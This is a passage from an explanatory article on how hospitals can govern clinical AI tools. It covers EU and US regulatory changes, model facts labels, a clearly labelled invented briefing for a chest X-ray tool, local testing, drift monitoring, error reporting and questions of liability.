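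These duties don't apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as most software that reads X-rays. An Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an old triage tool for years without these protections.

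The Act's duty on AI literacy is broader and started earlier, in February 2025. Article 4 originally required organisations that use AI to do what they could to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists literacy among the provisions the Omnibus changes, so a hospital shouldn't rely on guides to the original wording. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), advises organisations to keep proportionate records of their literacy measures. A short briefing on each model, with a record of who received it, would be a reasonable start.

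The United States is cutting its disclosure rules. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes this requirement and ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

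HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, so hospitals should save copies of the existing disclosures before then. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether new disclosure requirements will follow.

One of ONC's reasons was that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. But the FDA doesn't review all decision-support software. In 2016 Congress exempted some of it from medical device rules, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and became more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when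 only one is clinically appropriate.

This exemption might cover a program that recommends a drug and shows its reasons, but it can't cover a chest X-ray classifier, because the classifier analyses images. The exemption depends on clinicians being able to judge the program's reasons, and the trials of flawed advice suggest that they often can't.

States are adding their own duties. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that a California law, due to take effect in January 2027, will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. A target for how often doctors must accept a model's advice would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

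In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, also issued voluntary guidance for US hospitals. They recommend training staff on the tools they use, monitoring quality after a tool goes live and reporting AI-related safety events confidentially. A hospital that follows this advice has to write something down for its staff, and a well-known template exists for this.

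### The model facts label

In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published a one-page "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of sepsis. It was the first product label for AI in healthcare, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this kind of information to food nutrition labels in a letter about the US disclosure rule.

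Five kinds of information matter most to a clinician:

- *Purpose.* The label should state what the model predicts, for which patients and at what point in their care. A model that predicts sepsis in the next few hours, for example, doesn't confirm that a patient has it now.
- *Training population.* This covers where and when the developers collected their data and what kind of patients it came from. "100,000 X-rays" is much less useful than "adults at four city hospitals, 3% of them X-rayed in bed". A doctor can compare the second description with the patient.
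- *Accuracy by group.* The label should give results separately for groups in which they might differ, with the number of patients behind each figure. The groups can be ages, sexes or ethnic groups, but also types of scanner or wards.
- *Known failures.* These are situations in which somebody has tested the model and found that it does badly. A doctor needs to be able to recognise them. "Reduced accuracy in low-quality images" is too vague, whereas "misses one pneumonia in six on portable films" tells the doctor which films to look at again.
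- *When not to use it.* The US rule called this out-of-scope use. It differs from a known failure because there is often no evidence at all. A model that has never been near a child's X-ray might do well on one, but nobody has checked.

Duke later expanded the label to fit the 31 US attributes and lets anyone adapt it for free. The Coalition for Health AI has its own template, the Applied Model Card. Longer versions include details such as how the developer checks fairness and when it plans updates. These details help a committee decide whether to buy a model, but a doctor with a patient waiting can do little with them.

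### Do clinicians read labels?

The limited evidence suggests that few clinicians read the disclosures about a model. Developers told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with them, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The developers had an interest in saying so, because they bore the cost of producing the information. Still, a doctor in the middle of a shift seems unlikely to open a list of 31 items.

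Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters opposed ONC's proposal to remove the disclosures, and that some argued bedside clinicians had never been the main readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by the head of the company Precoh, makes the same case, arguing that purchasing officers and quality committees needed the disclosures to compare products and audit the ones they had bought. ONC originally had both audiences in mind. A passage quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy refers to the information's value to individual users as well as to organisations buying and installing a tool.

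If five committee members read a model's label and prohibit its use on children as a result, all 400 doctors in the hospital benefit without reading the label themselves. Low readership among doctors is therefore a weak argument for abolishing labels, but a good one for giving doctors something shorter.

Interviews with clinicians give some idea of what the shorter document should contain. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more. Sixteen people are too few to represent a profession, and what people ask for isn't always what helps them. But the difference suggests that a hospital shouldn't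 leave the briefing to the people who built or installed the model.

Doctors who read a briefing may not act on it. In Mozannar's experiment, people who had written down the right rule about an AI often failed to follow it. A hospital could check by asking 20 doctors, a week after they received the briefing, what they would do about a portable film that the model hadn't flagged. If most of them answered wrong, the hospital should rewrite the briefing or put its line about portable films beside the film itself.

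### A sample briefing

The tool, the hospital and all the numbers in this briefing are invented. The tool looks for pneumonia, which is common, and miliary tuberculosis (TB), which is rare. In miliary TB, the infection has spread through the blood and appears as tiny spots across both lungs.

| INVENTED EXAMPLE | ChestFlag 3.1: what you need to know |
|---|---|
| What it does | Flags possible pneumonia and possible miliary TB on adult chest X-rays. It looks for nothing else, so an unflagged film can still show a tumour or a collapsed lung. |
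| When not to use it | Patients under 18. Deciding whether treatment is working. |
| Training | 24,000 films with pneumonia and 38 with miliary TB, from four hospitals in another region. Only 3% of all the training films were portable. Here, 30% are. |
| Our test | 2,000 films in a row from this hospital: 200 with pneumonia, none with miliary TB. We also tested films from our only four miliary TB patients of the past ten years. |
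| Pneumonia flag | *Standard film:* right in 114 of 178 cases, about 2 in 3. *Portable film:* right in 66 of 182, about 1 in 3. Check the marked area and examine the patient before you treat. |
| No pneumonia flag | *Standard film:* 6 of 1,222 patients had pneumonia, about 1 in 200. *Portable film:* 14 of 418, about 1 in 30. Don't rule out pneumonia on a portable film because the flag is missing. |
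| Miliary TB flag | Probably a false alarm. All 10 flags in our 2,000 films were wrong. Show the film to a radiologist the same day anyway, because untreated miliary TB can kill. |
| No miliary TB flag | Don't take this as reassurance. The tool flagged 3 of our 4 past patients, too few to show how many it misses. If you suspect TB, test for it. |
| Second opinion | Call the duty radiologist, day or night, if you and the tool disagree about a portable film and the answer would change the treatment, or if you suspect TB. |
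| Errors | Click "AI error" beside the film. Report mistakes you caught as well as ones you didn't. If a patient may be in danger, phone the radiologist first. |
| Expiry | 31 October 2027, or the day the tool's version changes, whichever comes first. |

The briefing gives counts, such as "3 of our 4" for miliary TB, because "75% sensitivity" would sound like a measurement and hide how little evidence there is.

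The briefing also explains what a flag means and what its absence means, because the two call for different actions. A doctor couldn't infer from the tool's 90% overall accuracy for pneumonia that most of its flags on portable films are wrong. The tool raises a false alarm on 22% of portable films without pneumonia, compared with 5% of standard ones.

A radiologist checks every film that the model flags for miliary TB, even though the flag is probably wrong. This adds only ten checks in every 2,000 films, each taking a few minutes, and one of them might eventually save a life.

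### Testing the model locally

The developer can supply the training numbers, but only the hospital can supply most of the others. In the hospital that wrote the briefing, a flag on a standard film is right about 64% of the time. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have pneumonia, it would be right about 28% of the time, even if the tool's error rates were the same. Doctors there who used a copy of the briefing would trust flags far too much.

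A local test of the invented tool would take five steps:

1. The hospital takes films in the order they arrived. If staff picked out clear examples, the tool would look better than it is.
2. Two radiologists decide whether each patient had pneumonia, using later scans and laboratory results, without seeing the tool's answer. A third settles their disagreements.
3. The tool reads the same films silently, so that its output doesn't affect anyone's care.
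4. An analyst counts the four possible results (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct negatives) for each group in which the tool might do worse.
5. The committee decides whether to use the tool, for which patients and with what cutoff, and then writes the briefing.

Even 2,000 films leave some uncertainty. The tool found 66 of the 80 pneumonias on portable films (82.5%, confidence interval roughly 72% to 90%) and 114 of the 120 on standard films (95%, confidence interval about 89% to 98%). The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Splitting the portable films further, such as by age and ward, would soon leave groups too small for a useful estimate. For those groups, the briefing should say "not tested" and leave out the percentage.

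### Keeping the briefing true

An update to the model can make the briefing wrong. Suppose version 3.2 finds all 120 pneumonias on the standard films but only 62 of the 80 on the portable ones. That is 182 of 200 in total, two more than before, so the developer could truthfully announce an improvement. But the model misses 18 pneumonias on portable films, up from 14. If its false alarms haven't changed, 1 in 23 unflagged portable films now shows pneumonia, up from 1 in 30. The four extra misses could be chance, so the radiologists should review the films on which the two versions differ before the hospital switches.

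The hospital can do this only if it knows an update is coming, so the purchase contract should require notice and, ideally, let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Nonalgorithmic recommends also writing the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring them again with every update. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their licence and service agreements, since much of what certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts.

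The patients or equipment can change between updates. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, by Dinc and Ardic, recommends tracking how often clinicians override a system, whether its performance drifts, and whether its performance differs between groups of patients. The article is a viewpoint without new data, but the invented hospital can track all three with numbers it already has.

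How often the tool raises a flag is the simplest number to watch because it doesn't require waiting for confirmed diagnoses. At 1,000 films a month, the hospital should expect about 180 pneumonia flags, and chance would usually keep the count between about 156 and 204. A month with 215 needs an explanation. The tool may have changed, but the same tool would also produce about 215 flags if half of the films that month were portable instead of 30%. The analyst should therefore count standard and portable films separately.

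Overrides are harder to interpret. In the local test, 64% of the flags on portable films were wrong, so doctors should be rejecting most of them. If they reject only 20%, either the tool has improved or they have stopped checking. If the tool has not improved, about 58 of the 91 flags on these films each month are wrong, and doctors are accepting at least 40 of those. A manager who saw only the 80% agreement rate might think the tool was a success.

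A pilot scheme in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, shows why such records are useful. The scheme uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers had therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. These were decisions about payment, not diagnoses, but a hospital could make the same comparison if it stored both the model's answer and the final one.

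Neither flags nor overrides reveal the pneumonias that both the tool and the doctor missed, so a radiologist has to reread some unflagged films to find them. About 820 films a month go unflagged, and about 10 of them show pneumonia. A random sample of 82 would include only about one of these, while 82 unflagged portable films would include nearly three. The hospital could reread mostly portable films, plus a few standard ones in case the tool has developed a new weakness.

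### Reporting an error

AHRQ wants clinicians to be comfortable telling hospital leaders and developers how a model performs. They also need an easy way to do it. ONC's new rule still requires certified software to let users give feedback on what ONC calls evidence-based decision support tools, but it doesn't require this for predictive ones, so a hospital that buys a predictive model shouldn't assume it comes with a feedback button.

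A useful report needs only the patient and film, what the model showed, what the clinician found, and whether the mistake affected the patient's care. The software can fill in the model's version and the time. If the form takes longer than a minute, busy doctors will report only the most serious mistakes. The hospital should also tell the reporter what came of the report. In the invented hospital, a reply might be "We have had six reports like yours, all on films from the new portable machine, and have switched the tool off for that machine."

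Reports can expose a new kind of error, but they can't measure how common errors are. If the tool misses 10 pneumonias a month and staff report two, then six reports the next month could mean that the tool has got worse or that more staff have learned how to report. The random rereading is a much better guide to the error rate.

US hospitals must also report externally any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused. Reporting most other errors is optional, but the hospital should at least tell the developer, since other hospitals probably have the same software. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI favour confidential reporting so that hospitals can learn from one another's errors without exposing themselves or their staff.

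### Does a briefing just shift the blame?

A sceptical doctor might see the briefing as a way to protect the hospital legally. If the hospital has warned staff in writing that the tool misses pneumonia on portable films, and a patient dies after such a miss, the hospital can show that the doctor had read the warning. Medical boards already hold physicians responsible for their use of AI, and a written warning would make it harder for a doctor to defend missing the tool's error.

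The worry has some support. According to Mingels and Penders, clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands said they had little legal, organisational or structural support for responding to errors or uncertainty when they used AI. Hospitals and clinicians also told ONC that HTI-5 would leave them to vet AI themselves by removing the standard disclosures. ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will put their savings into innovation and not directly into lower prices, so hospitals shouldn't expect a discount to pay for the vetting.

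Withholding the information wouldn't help the doctor, though, because the doctor would be just as responsible for the missed pneumonia and would have had less chance of catching it. A warning is unfair when the doctor has no practical way to act on it, and the hospital can help fix that.

The invented briefing tells doctors to call a radiologist when they disagree with the tool about a portable film and the answer matters. A doctor who judged every portable film correctly would disagree with the tool on about 65 of the 300 each month, or roughly two a day. At five minutes per call, that would take ten minutes of a radiologist's day, and somewhat more if doctors also make mistakes. Most hospitals could find that time during the day. If nobody is available at night, the hospital has to pay for a remote radiologist or switch the tool off for portable films until morning. The sceptical doctor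 objects to the alternative, which is to leave the tool on and rely on the warning.

The same test applies to every line of a briefing. "Check the patient's previous films" is fair only if doctors can open them, and "use your clinical judgment" adds nothing. The hospital should also list its own duties, including who monitors the tool, how quickly they answer reports and who can switch it off. The list wouldn't bind a court or a medical board, but it would make it harder to blame one doctor for a failure of monitoring.

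Testing a tool locally is hardest for small hospitals, which may not have 2,000 recent films or anyone to analyse them. Several hospitals could measure error rates together, as long as each one works out what a flag means for its own patients. A hospital that can't do even that should write "We have not tested this tool here" at the top of the briefing. If its committee is reluctant to show staff that sentence, it should reconsider using the tool.
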